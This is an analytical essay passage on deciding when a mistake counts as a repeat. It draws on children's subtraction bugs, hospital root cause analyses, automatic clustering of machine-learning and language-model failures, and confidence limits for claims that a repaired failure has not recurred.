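Children may also lose one bug and acquire another. Brown and VanLehn call it "bug migration" when a child has different bugs on two tests only a few days apart. VanLehn adds that bugs can appear and disappear with no teaching in between, sometimes in the middle of a test.

Their explanation starts with a gap in the child's knowledge. Suppose that a pupil has not learned when to borrow. In the ones column of 63 − 29 she has to take 9 from 3, knows that she can't, and is stuck. Brown and VanLehn call this an impasse. A computer program might simply stop, but a child in a test will often improvise. (They call the improvisation a "repair", but it leaves the gap in place, so "patch" is a better word here.)

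She might leave the ones column blank and write only a 4 in the tens column, or give up on the sum. She might swap the digits and get 46. Or she might reason that if she had three apples and someone took nine, she would have none left, and write 40. Researchers have found all four of these bugs in children's work, and one gap can produce any of them.

VanLehn traces another gap to his pupils' textbooks. They introduced borrowing only with two-column problems, such as 65 − 19, where the column to borrow from is both the next one to the left and the leftmost one. VanLehn supposes that pupils remember both descriptions because they can't tell which one matters. In 365 − 109, the next column is the tens and the leftmost is the hundreds, so no column fits both descriptions and the pupil is stuck again.

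The table shows three patches for this impasse. The letters in the last column are problems on one pupil's test, which VanLehn reproduces.

| Patch | Answer to 365 − 109 | Problems on which the pupil used it |
|---|---|---|
| Add ten to the ones without taking it from anywhere | 266 | D, E, G |
| Borrow from the next column | 256 (correct) | H, I |
| Borrow from the leftmost column | 166 | K, M, N, P, Q, R, S |

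If the pupil worked through the test in order, the first bug did not come back after problem G. A teacher who had corrected it then could have claimed success, and the correct answers to H and I would have seemed to confirm it. At K the pupil began to make a different mistake, which counts as a repeat if we group mistakes by the gap in knowledge behind them rather than by bug. According to VanLehn, the pupil had the same incomplete knowledge throughout, even when answering H and I correctly.

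The disappearance of a bug is therefore poor evidence that a child has learned to avoid the mistake. VanLehn stresses that bugs describe systematic errors without explaining them, which makes them similar to Hollnagel's phenotypes. If a teacher counts each bug as a separate mistake, then when a child switches from one bug to another, the teacher will count one mistake as several.

Grouping by bug can also merge mistakes that have different causes. In Brown and VanLehn's theory, one pupil may abandon 63 − 29 because she doesn't know that it requires borrowing. Another may know that she has to reduce the 6, but not that she should then add ten to the 3. Both pupils leave the answer blank, and Brown and VanLehn give them the same bug, although they need different lessons.

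### Evidence for a shared gap

Nobody can observe the gap directly, so the claim that two bugs come from the same gap needs support. Without it, a teacher could attribute any two wrong answers to a shared gap.

Part of the support comes from the pattern of migration between bugs. Brown and VanLehn report that only certain bugs seem to turn into each other. They propose that children produce these bugs by patching the same impasse in different ways. If so, a child should not move between bugs that come from different impasses. VanLehn writes in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* that his 1982 study confirmed the prediction that certain bugs would replace others within a short time.

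However, Brown and VanLehn had already treated the proposal about migration as an extra hypothesis, so they would count its success as support for their theory but not its failure as a refutation. That is reasonable for a theory meant mainly to explain which bugs exist, but anyone who uses it to call two mistakes the same needs the extra hypothesis to be true.

The theory has a mixed record of predicting which bugs exist. It generates 33 subtraction procedures. Researchers had seen 16 of them in children's work by September 1979 and 21 by December, so the theory had predicted some bugs before anyone found them. Of the other 12, one is correct subtraction, ten were still unobserved, and one is so absurd that experts thought no child would ever follow it. However, Brown and VanLehn's list then contained 89 observed bugs (VanLehn later gave the figure as 76), and the theory could not derive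 68 of them, so it did not identify a gap for most known bugs. VanLehn later added an account of how children learn from examples, which explained borrowing from the leftmost column.

The pupil's test shows that a child can switch between patches within about an hour, but not that most children do. A percentage of children with "stable" errors would be hard to interpret without knowing whether "stable" described their bugs or their gaps.

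Repeated tests of the same children would help, but VanLehn calls such data notoriously hard to get. He relied mainly on testing different children at different stages of the course, which can show which bugs are common at each stage but not whether an individual keeps one. In *Finding their way*, Di Lonardo Burr, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 1,055 pupils four times during Grades 4 and 5 to see how stable their misconceptions about fractions were. The researchers registered their scheme for classifying errors in advance, which makes it harder to decide, after seeing two wrong answers, that both reveal the same misconception.

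### Repeated events in hospitals

Organisations can repeat a mistake even if nobody in them does. A surgical team that leaves a sponge inside a patient may never have done so before, even though another team in the same hospital did it last year. Since 1997 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required them to respond to the most serious events with a root cause analysis, in which a team reconstructs what happened, looks for the conditions that contributed, and proposes changes.

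Root cause analysis aims to prevent a recurrence but does not specify what would count as one. *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis*, which examines a Scottish teaching hospital, cites a definition from the literature of a root cause as something that, if corrected, would prevent "similar incidents". Goodman would have pointed out that someone still has to specify in what respect the incidents are similar.

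Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, looked at whether the same types of event came back. They collected all 302 root cause analyses that a 750-bed teaching hospital in New York State had carried out from 2001 to 2008. To define the types, they read the summary of each event and assigned it to a category, adding categories as they went along. They ended up with 26, including these:

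| Event type | Events, 2001–2008 |
|---|---|
| Complication of a procedure | 63 |
| Cardiopulmonary arrest | 41 |
| Object left inside a patient | 25 |
| Error in giving medication | 13 |
| Surgery or procedure at the wrong site | 9 |
| Equipment failure | 1 |

This is a rather uneven form of surface grouping. It mixes what the staff did ("wrong site") with what happened to the patient ("cardiopulmonary arrest"). Another category is "unknown cause of death", so two deaths can belong to the same type because nobody could explain either.

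Kellogg and colleagues conclude that several types of event recurred despite repeated analyses, and single out retained objects, medication errors and wrong-site surgery. They do not calculate an overall recurrence rate, but if every event after the first in its category counts as a repeat, their figures give a rate of 91% (276 of 302 events). This rate mainly reflects how broad the categories are. If all serious events were in a single category, 301 would be repeats.

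The 25 retained objects are better evidence, because "object left inside a patient" is a fairly narrow type and surgeons agree that it should not happen. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year. If that number was steady and all the objects were left during operations, this happened about once in every 11,000 operations. It kept happening throughout the eight years, and the hospital analysed every case.

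Kellogg and colleagues suspect that the remedies were too weak. Of the 499 changes proposed in the analyses, 20% were training and 15% were reminders of existing policy. Safety engineers generally expect these to be less effective than redesigning equipment or removing the hazard. In one case, after a sponge was left in a patient, the investigators decided that the policy on counting sponges was effective as written, blamed human error, and proposed emphasising the policy again at staff meetings.

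This explanation is plausible, but the study can't establish it. There was no similar hospital without root cause analyses for comparison, so the number of retained objects might have been higher without the analyses. Only 106 of the 302 analyses proposed any changes. In the other 196, the investigators decided that care met the required standard and that no action was needed. A repeat of the same type of event after one of these would not be evidence that a remedy had failed. The published tables do not show how many of the 106 concerned retained objects.

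Or the events may have had different causes. In a second sponge case, the staff's count came up short, so they ordered an X-ray, but it missed the sponge because it did not cover the whole abdomen. The investigators recommended that surgeons and radiologists agree on which area to image. That might prevent another incomplete X-ray, but it would not help a patient whose team miscounts and never orders one. The hospital could fix each cause in turn and still find sponges in patients, just as the pupil could lose one bug and still get sums wrong.

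The repeated events may have involved different people, since the hospital employed 597 trainee doctors and many of them must have moved on during the eight years. If a new surgeon makes the same mistake as her predecessor, the hospital has repeated it, either because the lesson did not reach her or because whatever led her predecessor to make it was still there.

Other research on root cause analysis does little to show how often the same cause returns. In *Our first review*, Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020) examined two years of analyses from 43 public hospitals and institutes in Hong Kong and graded the recommendations as strong, medium or weak. These grades are predictions of whether a remedy will work, which only later events can confirm. In *Root Cause Analysis Gone Wrong*, Peerally and Dixon-Woods write that it remains unclear whether the method improves patient safety. A more recent study,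 *Exploring a root cause analysis team's experience with involving patients*, still reports doubts about whether it prevents recurrence.

Looking for a single root cause is also a problem. Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2016) argue in *The problem with root cause analysis* that the name encourages investigators to tell a simple story with one or a few causes, when several conditions usually interact. If the report on the first sponge mentions only a careless count, nobody can later check whether a noisy operating theatre or a change of staff halfway through contributed to both that event and the next one. The hospital would know that a sponge had been left behind again, but not whether properly carrying out any of its earlier recommendations would have prevented it.

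## Grouping machine-learning failures automatically

Kellogg and colleagues sorted 302 hospital events by reading a summary of each. A company testing a machine-learning model may have hundreds of thousands of wrong answers, too many for anyone to read. It usually can't trace them to a faulty line of code either, because the model's behaviour comes from millions of numbers adjusted during training. Researchers have therefore written programs that sort the failures into groups.

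Another reason to look for groups is that machine-learning developers, unlike software testers, do not count a single error as a bug, as Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*. Developers expect some wrong answers and look for a systematic problem behind many of them.

### From wrong answers to named clusters

Most methods follow four steps:

1. Collect the model's wrong outputs.
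2. Turn each one into a vector (a list of numbers), usually with the help of another model. Researchers call this vector an embedding.
3. Run a clustering program, which puts vectors that lie close together in the same group.
4. Give each group a name.

Each step involves a choice about what counts as the same mistake. Suppose a hospital buys a program that looks for lung tumours on X-rays. If the hospital collects only missed tumours, false alarms can't be grouped as a type of mistake. If the embedding doesn't record any information about which scanner took the image, the errors from one bad scanner can't be grouped together either.

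The choice of distance matters too. Here the embedding of each missed tumour has just two numbers:

| Missed tumour | Size | Brightness of the image (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 mm | 2 |
| B | 12 mm | 9 |
| C | 20 mm | 2 |

The usual distance between two vectors is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. From A to B that is √(2² + 7²), or about 7.3, and from A to C it is 10, so a program that has to make two clusters will put A with B. If the hospital records size in centimetres, the distance from A to B is about 7.0 and from A to C only 1.0, so the program will put A with C. By choosing a unit, the hospital chooses how much weight size gets, and by the ugly duckling theorem it can't avoid choosing weights. The numbers in a real embedding have no units, but their relative scale still determines how much each difference counts.

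The number of clusters determines the number of repeats. If the three missed tumours are grouped into one cluster, two of them count as repeats of an earlier miss. With two clusters there is one repeat, and with three there are none.

Naming a cluster can again change which failures count as the same type. If someone names the cluster of A and C "dark images", a missed fracture on a dark image fits the name, although its vector may be far from theirs. A person who sorts failures by name and a program that sorts them by distance may then disagree about whether the next failure is a repeat.

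### Kleinberg's theorem

It would be convenient if a clustering method could work out the right groups from the distances alone. In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proved that no method can meet three plausible conditions at once:

- **Scale.** Multiplying every distance by the same number doesn't change the groups.
- **Richness.** Every possible grouping is the result for some set of distances.
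- **Consistency.** If members of the same group move closer together and members of different groups move further apart, the groups stay the same.

To prove this, suppose a method meets all three conditions. By richness, there is a set of distances, P, for which it puts all the failures in one group, and another, Q, for which it puts each failure in its own group. Multiply all the distances in P by a number large enough to make each one larger than the corresponding distance in Q. By the scale condition, all the failures are still in one group. Now shrink each distance until it equals the one in Q. This only moves members of the same group closer together, so by consistency they stay in one group. But the method puts each failure in its own group for Q, which is a contradiction.

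The usual reply is that consistency is too strict a condition. If ten failures in one group move closer together and form two tight sets of five, a sensible method might now report two groups, although no two failures have moved apart. Another reply is that users often fix the number of groups in advance, which gives up richness but lets some methods meet the other two conditions.

These replies are good reasons to keep using clustering. They also confirm that even after we agree how to measure similarity, we still have to choose which conditions to give up. Methods that give up different conditions can find different numbers of repeats in the same failures.

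### Slice discovery

Researchers have studied automatic grouping, which they call slice discovery, most closely in classifiers, models that assign each input to one of several classes. A slice is a set of inputs that share a feature and on which the model does worse than average. For example, some models that detect collapsed lungs on X-rays learned to rely on chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. These models often miss the condition in patients without a drain, which can be fatal.

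*DOMINO* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that later work often uses for comparison. Domino embeds each input with a model trained on pairs of inputs and texts, so that a picture and a matching phrase get similar vectors. It then clusters the inputs by their vectors, their correct classes and the classifier's predictions, and uses the same kind of vector to find a phrase that describes each cluster.

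To test a method like this, researchers need slices they already know about. Eyuboglu and colleagues set up 1,235 tests of three kinds. In the first, a subclass was rare in the training data; in the second, the right answer was correlated with something irrelevant, as with the chest drains; and in the third, one subclass had many wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the known slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced the exact name of the slice in 35% of the tests.

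These figures could understate Domino's success, because a trained classifier may also do badly on slices that nobody has labelled, and finding one of those doesn't count as a success. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore included simulated classifiers that made their other errors at random.

Eyuboglu and colleagues call a slice coherent if its members share a concept that a person can understand. "X-rays without chest drains" is a coherent slice, but two errors in it could still have different causes.

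### Wrong for the same reason

*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) sets a stricter standard. It calls a slice coherent if the model's predictions on it are "wrong for the same reason", and it looks for that reason in the training data.

Their method, InfEmbed, asks how much the model's loss on a test example (a measure of how wrong it is) would change if one training example were missing. The answers for all the training examples form a long list, and two test examples with similar lists count as having similar causes. Retraining the model without each example in turn would take far too long, so Wang and colleagues estimate the change with an influence function:

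*I*(*z*′, *z*) = ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *z*′ is the training example and *z* is the test example. The gradient ∇*L* measures how the loss on an example responds to a small change in each model parameter, and *H*⁻¹ adjusts for how quickly those responses change. InfEmbed compresses the long list into a shorter vector and applies K-means, a standard method for dividing vectors into K clusters.

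Wang and colleagues also work out what this means in a simple case, where only the last layer of the model counts. Two examples then tend to end up in the same cluster if this product is high:

(*y* − *p*)·(*y*′ − *p*′) × *x*·*x*′

The dot means we multiply matching entries and add the results. The vector *x* is the model's internal representation of the input, *y* is the correct answer and *p* holds the model's probabilities.

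Suppose the hospital's program misses a tumour. The correct answer is (1, 0), meaning "tumour", and the program's probabilities are (0.1, 0.9), so the difference is (0.9, −0.9). On a second missed tumour the difference is (0.8, −0.8), and on a false alarm it is (−0.8, 0.8). The first factor is 0.72 + 0.72 = 1.44 for the two missed tumours, but −1.44 for the first missed tumour and the false alarm. Even if the program represents all three images identically, InfEmbed will tend to separate the false alarm from the other two.

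In this simple case, errors happen for "the same reason" when the model makes similar mistakes on inputs it represents similarly. This is still close to surface grouping, except that the model's own representation determines which inputs look alike. The full method also uses earlier layers, so it can take more into account. However, the influence of the training data is only one kind of cause. If a damaged scanner blurs some of the hospital's images, the errors share an obvious cause, but InfEmbed could still put them in different groups because different training images influenced them.

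InfEmbed also needs a value for K. Since users may not know what to choose, Wang and colleagues offer a version in which the user specifies the kind of slice to look for, such as one with at least 50 examples and an accuracy below 60%. The program splits clusters repeatedly and stops splitting a cluster once it qualifies. This version is easier to use, but a large cluster that qualifies early may contain two problems that one more split would have separated.

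Wang and colleagues report that InfEmbed did better than earlier methods on two benchmarks. Both measure how well a method recovers slices that researchers already know, so good results on them are weaker evidence than showing that the errors in a slice share a cause.

### Small slices or large ones

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) looks for the causes of errors inside the model. The method works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts, such as whether a patch of skin is dark or asymmetrical, and then use only those predictions to reach an answer, such as whether the patch shows a melanoma. CB-SLICE finds the concepts that most affect the wrong answers, clusters the errors by what the model predicted for those concepts, and names each cluster after the concepts that most distinguish it.

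In one test, Konforti and colleagues had a model add pairs of handwritten digits. In one slice, the model misread a 3 on the right as a 2 and so answered 5 instead of 6. In another, it read both digits correctly as 1 but still got the sum wrong. The researchers had coloured 90% of the 1-and-1 pairs red, so the model had seen few uncoloured ones. The first slice suggests a fault in the stage that recognises concepts and the second a fault in the stage that combines them, a difference that the wrong answers alone would not show.

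Konforti and colleagues prefer several small, uniform slices to one large slice. To score a method, they match each known group of errors with the discovered slice that fits it best, then measure what share of that slice belongs to the group. A method that divides a known group of 100 errors into ten slices of ten, with nothing else in them, gets a perfect score even though it treats one type of error as ten.

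They accept this because a large slice can hide differences that matter when a developer is deciding how to repair the model, such as what data to collect next. In a test with photographs of faces, the known group of blond men might include young men and men with rosy cheeks, and the model might fail on each for a different reason.

For someone counting repeats, the same preference risks splitting one mistake into too many types. If the 100 errors occurred one after another, grouping them as one type gives 99 repeats, while grouping them as ten types gives 90. Promising that one of the ten slices won't return would also mean as little as promising that a stack hash won't. Herter and colleagues made the opposite choice for GPTrace, their program for sorting crashes.

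CB-SLICE also depends on the list of concepts. It can't name a slice "taken with a flash" if nobody has labelled that concept, and Konforti and colleagues concede that it may work less well with incomplete or unreliable labels. They suggest increasing the number of slices until the program's measure of fit stops improving. They demonstrate this only on the digit dataset, where the improvement stopped at between five and ten slices.

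### What fifteen people saw in the slices

Someone who looks at a slice has to guess what its members have in common, and the guess may be wrong. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how often people guess correctly. The researchers trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Domino and another method, PlaneSpot, each supplied 20 slices, four per object. For comparison, the researchers added 20 sets of photographs chosen at random from those in which the model had missed the object.

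The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each looked at 12 sets of 20 photographs without knowing which method had produced each set. For each set, they described a group on which the model seemed to do badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". Three people described each set, which made 180 descriptions.

The researchers then looked for photographs that fitted each description, whether or not the model had failed on them, and calculated a gap:

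gap = accuracy on photographs of the object − accuracy on those that fit the description

They counted a description as correct if the model's detection rate was more than 20 percentage points lower on photographs matching the description than on all photographs of the same object. For example, if the model finds broccoli in 70% of all broccoli photographs but in only 45% of those with pizza, the gap is 25 points and "broccoli on pizza" counts as correct. They excluded 44 descriptions for which they couldn't find at least 15 suitable photographs, which left 136.

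| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fitted, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino did significantly better than random errors. The three stayed in the same order when the researchers moved the threshold of 20 points.

For Domino and PlaneSpot together, 61% of the descriptions were correct. In the other 39%, the model did not do much worse on the group the slice seemed to show, so its failures on the displayed photographs were an unreliable guide to how it did on the whole group.

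Slices that looked uniform were no more trustworthy. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, it was correct 60% of the time, almost the same as the overall rate. The number of fitting photographs was not significantly correlated with the size of the gap (correlation 0.08).

Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the methods look for errors, and so may select a group's failures and leave out its successes. If a model found the train in 900 of 1,000 photographs of trains in snow, 20 of the 100 failures would still look like convincing evidence that it can't see trains in snow. A developer who then promised that this failure would not recur would be promising to fix a weakness the model never had.

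The participants also disagreed with each other. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and each gave a different one for 30%. One cluster can therefore become two or three types when different people name it.

The study is small and covers one model. Specialists in the subject of the photographs might have done better than students. Some participants asked to see other photographs to check their guesses, as an ordinary user of these tools could. Even so, the results give a strong reason not to treat a neat cluster as an established type of failure.

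To check a description, a developer needs more cases that fit it. Yang and colleagues built a program, SemSlicer, that uses a language model to find them. In their example, a developer suspects that a filter for toxic comments flags harmless ones about Muslims. A search for "muslim" or "islam" misses many relevant comments. SemSlicer, given the word "Muslim", also picks out a comment about recent politics in Turkey, so the language model partly determines how broad the category is.

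Starting from a description has an advantage over clustering for checking whether a failure has returned, because the description can stay the same when new failures arrive, while clusters may change whenever the clustering program runs on new data. But developers tend to choose descriptions that are easy to apply. Yang and colleagues looked at 20 popular projects on a site for sharing test results and found 17 criteria for picking out slices. All but one came from existing labels or simple rules, such as text length.

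### A test by retraining

Repair grouping is a stricter test of a cluster. A developer retrains the model on its original data plus half of the cluster's failures, with the right answers attached. If the failures have a single source, the model should also improve on the other half, while its performance on other clusters should change little.

Suppose that the hospital's program has clusters of errors on dark images, on small tumours and on images from a portable scanner. The hospital retrains it on 50 of the 100 errors on dark images and gets these results:

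| Errors tested | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Dark images, the other half | 50 | 6 |
| Small tumours | 100 | 95 |
| Portable scanner | 100 | 20 |

The errors on dark images appear to belong together, and the errors on small tumours appear to have a different source. But the same retraining also fixed most of the errors from the portable scanner, so the clustering program has probably split one problem into two clusters. If the model had still misread half of the held-back dark images, the dark-image cluster might have combined two problems.

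Before drawing these conclusions, the hospital should also retrain the program on 50 errors chosen at random, since any extra training may help a little. It should repeat each run, because training involves chance. It should also check the images that the program used to get right, because a change that makes the program get those wrong isn't an improvement in Mili's sense of relative correctness.

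The test also has the weaknesses of repair grouping. Retraining can alter millions of parameters at once, so it is much less specific than correcting one line of code. With enough new data, retraining might fix every cluster, just as withdrawing the Therac-25 would have prevented every overdose. A cluster can also pass too easily if it contains several X-rays of the same patient, because training on some of them may fix the others without improving how the program reads other patients' X-rays.

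### Sorting the errors of language models

Language models produce text, so another language model can read their wrong answers and explain what went wrong. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to the answers of 83 models on 35 datasets. ErrorMap is the method, and ErrorAtlas is the resulting list of error types.

They sampled about a tenth of the failures, or roughly 7,000. For each one, a language model compared the wrong answer with a reference answer and with other models' correct answers when these were available. It then identified the first major error and gave it a short label. Over several rounds, it merged the labels into 17 broader categories and assigned each error to one of them. The most common category was "Logical Reasoning Error", followed by "Missing Required Element" and "Computation Error".

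Labelling only the first major error keeps the counting simple, but it can make an old mistake look new. Suppose a hotel charges 80 euros a night plus 5 euros tax, and someone asks a model for the cost of three nights. The right answer is 255 euros. The model overlooks the tax and also works out 3 × 80 as 250. It misread the question first, so the answer might be labelled "Specification Misinterpretation". The next version of the model includes the tax but still gets 250 for the multiplication, so its answer of 265 is labelled "Computation Error". The records would show that one mistake had gone and another had appeared, although the model made the same arithmetic mistake both times.

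The list mixes different kinds of grouping, as did the hospital categories Kellogg and colleagues used. "Output Formatting Error" describes what an answer looks like, while "Specification Misinterpretation" suggests why it went wrong. Still, the categories improve on sorting errors by subject or by test. In three benchmarks known for difficult reasoning, about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning, such as mistakes in counting or calculation.

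To check the categories, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues gave another language model an error, its assigned category and a second category chosen at random. The model chose the assigned category 92% of the time. The test is easy because a random alternative is often plainly wrong and guessing would score 50%. The result shows that the labels usually fit, but two errors that fit the same label could still have unrelated sources.

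Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) chose the embedding in *PROBELLM* to avoid grouping failures by topic, which they say tends to happen when a program embeds only the question. For example, a model might miss one chemistry question because of an arithmetic error and another because it gets a fact wrong, then make a similar arithmetic error when counting the years between two historical dates. Embedding only the questions would group the two chemistry failures together, though the first has more in common with the one about dates.

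Their program, ProbeLLM, therefore has a language model describe each error, and it embeds the question and the description together. It then clusters the embeddings with a method that can leave out isolated failures. To name a cluster, another language model looks at typical members and at failures near the edge, each paired with a similar question that the tested model answered correctly. These pairs help show where the problem stops, which participants in the study by Johnson and colleagues could not see from errors alone.

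The topic of a question still influences the grouping somewhat, because the embedding includes the question. When Huang and colleagues trace failures across several generations of models, the clusters they pick out have names such as "Nuclear Dynamics" and "Hyperfine Splitting", which are physics topics rather than types of mistake.

Their results also show that the clusters depend on which failures a tester collects. Failures by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on existing benchmarks formed two clusters, while those ProbeLLM found by generating new questions formed eleven. Across five models, between 32% and 51% of the failures ProbeLLM found did not fit any cluster. If one of those happened again, a count based on clusters could miss the repeat.

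Huang and colleagues also trained two models on failures that ProbeLLM had found. The models improved on other error-prone questions without getting worse on general ones, and the gains levelled off after about 150 to 200 examples. This resembles the retraining test, but the main results are for whole benchmarks, so they don't show whether training on one cluster fixed the other failures in that cluster without affecting other clusters.

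### Three filters for half of the errors

Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, group failures by the filter that would block them. A filter is a short program that checks an answer while the model is writing it and rejects it if it matches a known error pattern. To make the filters, they collect a model's failures, sort them by error type where a checking program reports one, and ask a larger language model to write filters for each group. They keep a filter only if it catches failures and rejects almost none of the model's valid answers.

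The clearest result comes from tests in which Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, wrote programs in MLIR, a language used inside compilers. The three most active filters caught 51.7% of the model's invalid programs, and all 20 filters caught 74.2%. One filter caught 35% by itself by rejecting three commands that do not exist. For that model and task, a large share of the failures repeated a few patterns.

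Results vary widely elsewhere. Across the 20 combinations of five models and four tasks that Kim and colleagues tested, the top three filters caught between 0% and 75.5% of the errors, and they caught more than half in only five combinations. They caught none of the errors that Gemma 3 12B made in the programming language TypeScript, because the model made too few for the method to learn from. Kim and colleagues list this as a general limitation, so their figures may have little bearing on models that are already good at a task.

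Filters also differ in how well they carry over from one model to another. In MLIR, a model's own filters caught 69% of its errors on average, while filters made for other models caught 24%. The gap was smaller for summaries that leaked private information, at 83% and 68%, because all the models tended to leak names.

In TypeScript, filters seemed to carry over almost perfectly from one model to another, but partly because they also rejected good answers. One filter rejected answers that began with a blank space, because such answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B were almost always empty. Gemma often puts a blank line before a correct answer, so the same filter rejected most of its answers, including correct ones.

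### Events, labels, hidden modes and interventions

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, propose four levels that help to keep these methods apart. Five of the six authors are independent researchers and the sixth works at the security company Palo Alto Networks. They base their argument mainly on other researchers' published results. The examples in the table are invented:

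| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | A wrong total in one answer on Monday |
| Label | "Computation Error" |
| Hidden mode | Whatever makes the model lose track of carried digits |
| Intervention | Giving the model a calculator |

An event is a token, and it can be assigned a type at each of the other three levels: label, hidden mode and intervention. ErrorAtlas supplies labels, InfEmbed and CB-SLICE try to get closer to hidden modes, and the filters are interventions. Arbuzov and colleagues treat labels as a rough guide to the hidden modes and admit that nobody has independently measured how well the two match.

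They add that one intervention often addresses errors with several different labels. A model that can run short programs, for example, may stop making mistakes in calculation, counting and unit conversion. ErrorAtlas puts these in three separate categories, but grouping errors by the intervention that fixes them would put them in one.

Arbuzov and colleagues also claim that new types become rare quickly. They assume that the number of known types grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of failures observed. To find *q* types, one then needs at least

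*T* = exp((*q* − *A*) / *σ*)

failures, where *A* and *σ* are constants for the setting. With their cautious estimate of 1.85 for *σ*, finding five more types could take about 15 times as many failures.

This part of the proposal is weak. Arbuzov and colleagues concede that their estimate comes from the final totals of published lists, and that nobody has counted how many types of failure appear as failures accumulate in one setting. The totals also depend on how broad the researchers made their categories. ErrorAtlas has 17 categories partly because its method repeatedly merges labels, so that total doesn't show that models have few hidden failure modes.

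They limit their more hopeful claims to a stated period in which the kinds of task, users, sources of information and standards for judging answers stay the same. If any of these changes enough, different failures become possible. Their list does not include the model, although a new version could fail in new ways even if nothing else changed.

### After an update

None of these studies tests whether clusters from one version of a model predict which failures return in the next version, though that would be the most useful test.

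Huang and colleagues link similar failures across generations of GPT and Mistral models, and find that some clusters persist while others appear only once. But they describe this pattern afterwards rather than predict it. Their program, ProbeLLM, also adapts its questions to each model, so a cluster may vanish because the questions no longer cover its subject. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare error types in Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which shows how two related models differ but not which errors a later model will make.

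Kim and colleagues observed what happens after a repair, though they changed the filters and not the model. Before filtering, 260 of 500 TypeScript programs by Qwen2.5-1.5B contained one kind of syntax error. After the first round of filters, only 7 did, but another kind of error rose from 23 programs to 51. The filters make the model replace each rejected attempt with a new one, which can fail in a different way. A tester who tracked only the first kind of error would therefore have overestimated how much the filters reduced the total number of invalid programs.

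A developer could test the prediction with existing methods. They could cluster the old version's failures, write down which clusters they expect to return after the update, and keep the embedding and cluster boundaries fixed. They would then give the new version fresh questions and check whether its failures fell into the predicted clusters. The predictions would also have to do better than a simple baseline, such as guessing that the new version will fail on the same topics as the old one.

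## How the choice of category can empty a claim of non-recurrence

A developer who makes no such prediction can still repair something, wait, and report that the failure has not come back. The report may be true but provide no evidence about the repair, because the developer also chose which failures count as a recurrence.

The choice of category can make a claim of non-recurrence uninformative in four ways. The category may be so narrow that nobody would have expected a repeat anyway. It may depend on a cause that only the person making the claim can identify. That person may redraw the category after a later failure. Or the category may be so broad that a repeat is certain whatever the repair did.

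A hypothetical railway could use any of the four. Its chatbot sells tickets, and in 100,000 sessions it sells 40 for the wrong day. Eighteen of those are for trains that leave just after midnight, and one is for a customer who asked to travel on "the Sunday after Easter". The railway then changes the software.

### A type that was unlikely to recur anyway

Suppose nobody gets a ticket for the wrong day in the next 50,000 sessions. The railway can then truthfully say that no wrong-day ticket has recurred and, by the nesting rule, that the Easter mistake has not recurred. But the two claims differ greatly as evidence that the repair worked.

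If the repair did nothing, the railway should have expected *m* failures, where *m* is the old failure rate multiplied by the number of new sessions. If sessions fail independently, the chance of seeing no failures is then about e⁻ᵐ.

| | Any wrong-day ticket | Wrong-day ticket after an Easter request |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 100,000 sessions before the repair | 40 | 1 |
| Failures expected in the next 50,000 if the repair did nothing | 20 | 0.5 |
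| Chance of seeing none | About 2 in a billion | About 61% |

Even if the repair did nothing, there would be a 60% chance of seeing no Easter mistakes in 50,000 sessions, though at least one wrong-day ticket would be almost certain.

These figures wrongly treat the old rates as exactly known. We can avoid this by calculating the chance that all the failures would fall in the first 100,000 of the 150,000 sessions if the repair changed nothing. Each failure has a two-thirds chance of falling there, so the chance is about 1 in 11 million for all 40 failures and 67% for the single Easter failure, which leaves the conclusion unchanged. The assumption that the failures are independent matters more. If all 40 happened on one afternoon when a server was faulty, they count as one event, and 50,000 sessions without another is weak evidence that the repair worked.

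Doctors use a shortcut called the rule of three for such cases. If an event has not happened in *n* trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*. At that rate, the chance of seeing no events in *n* trials is about e⁻³, or 5%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend the rule for samples of more than 30 patients and advise surgeons to remember it when they read reports of operations with no complications.

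For the railway, the limit is 3 in 50,000, or 6 in 100,000, for both types. This is well below the old rate of wrong-day tickets (40 in 100,000) but above the old rate of Easter mistakes (1 in 100,000). The same sessions therefore rule out the old rate for the broad type but not for the narrow one. The railway would need 300,000 sessions without an Easter mistake to bring the limit down to the old Easter rate. The railway could have given a lower limit even before the repair, because one failure in 100,000 sessions gives an upper limit of about 4.7 in 100,000.

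*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits to be on the safe side may backfire in later calculations, and recommends combining the new data with what is already known. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the caution compounds when someone combines several limits. If the railway divided its wrong-day tickets into 40 narrow types and added up their limits, it would get 240 in 100,000, six times the old rate, even though the chatbot has stopped making the mistake.

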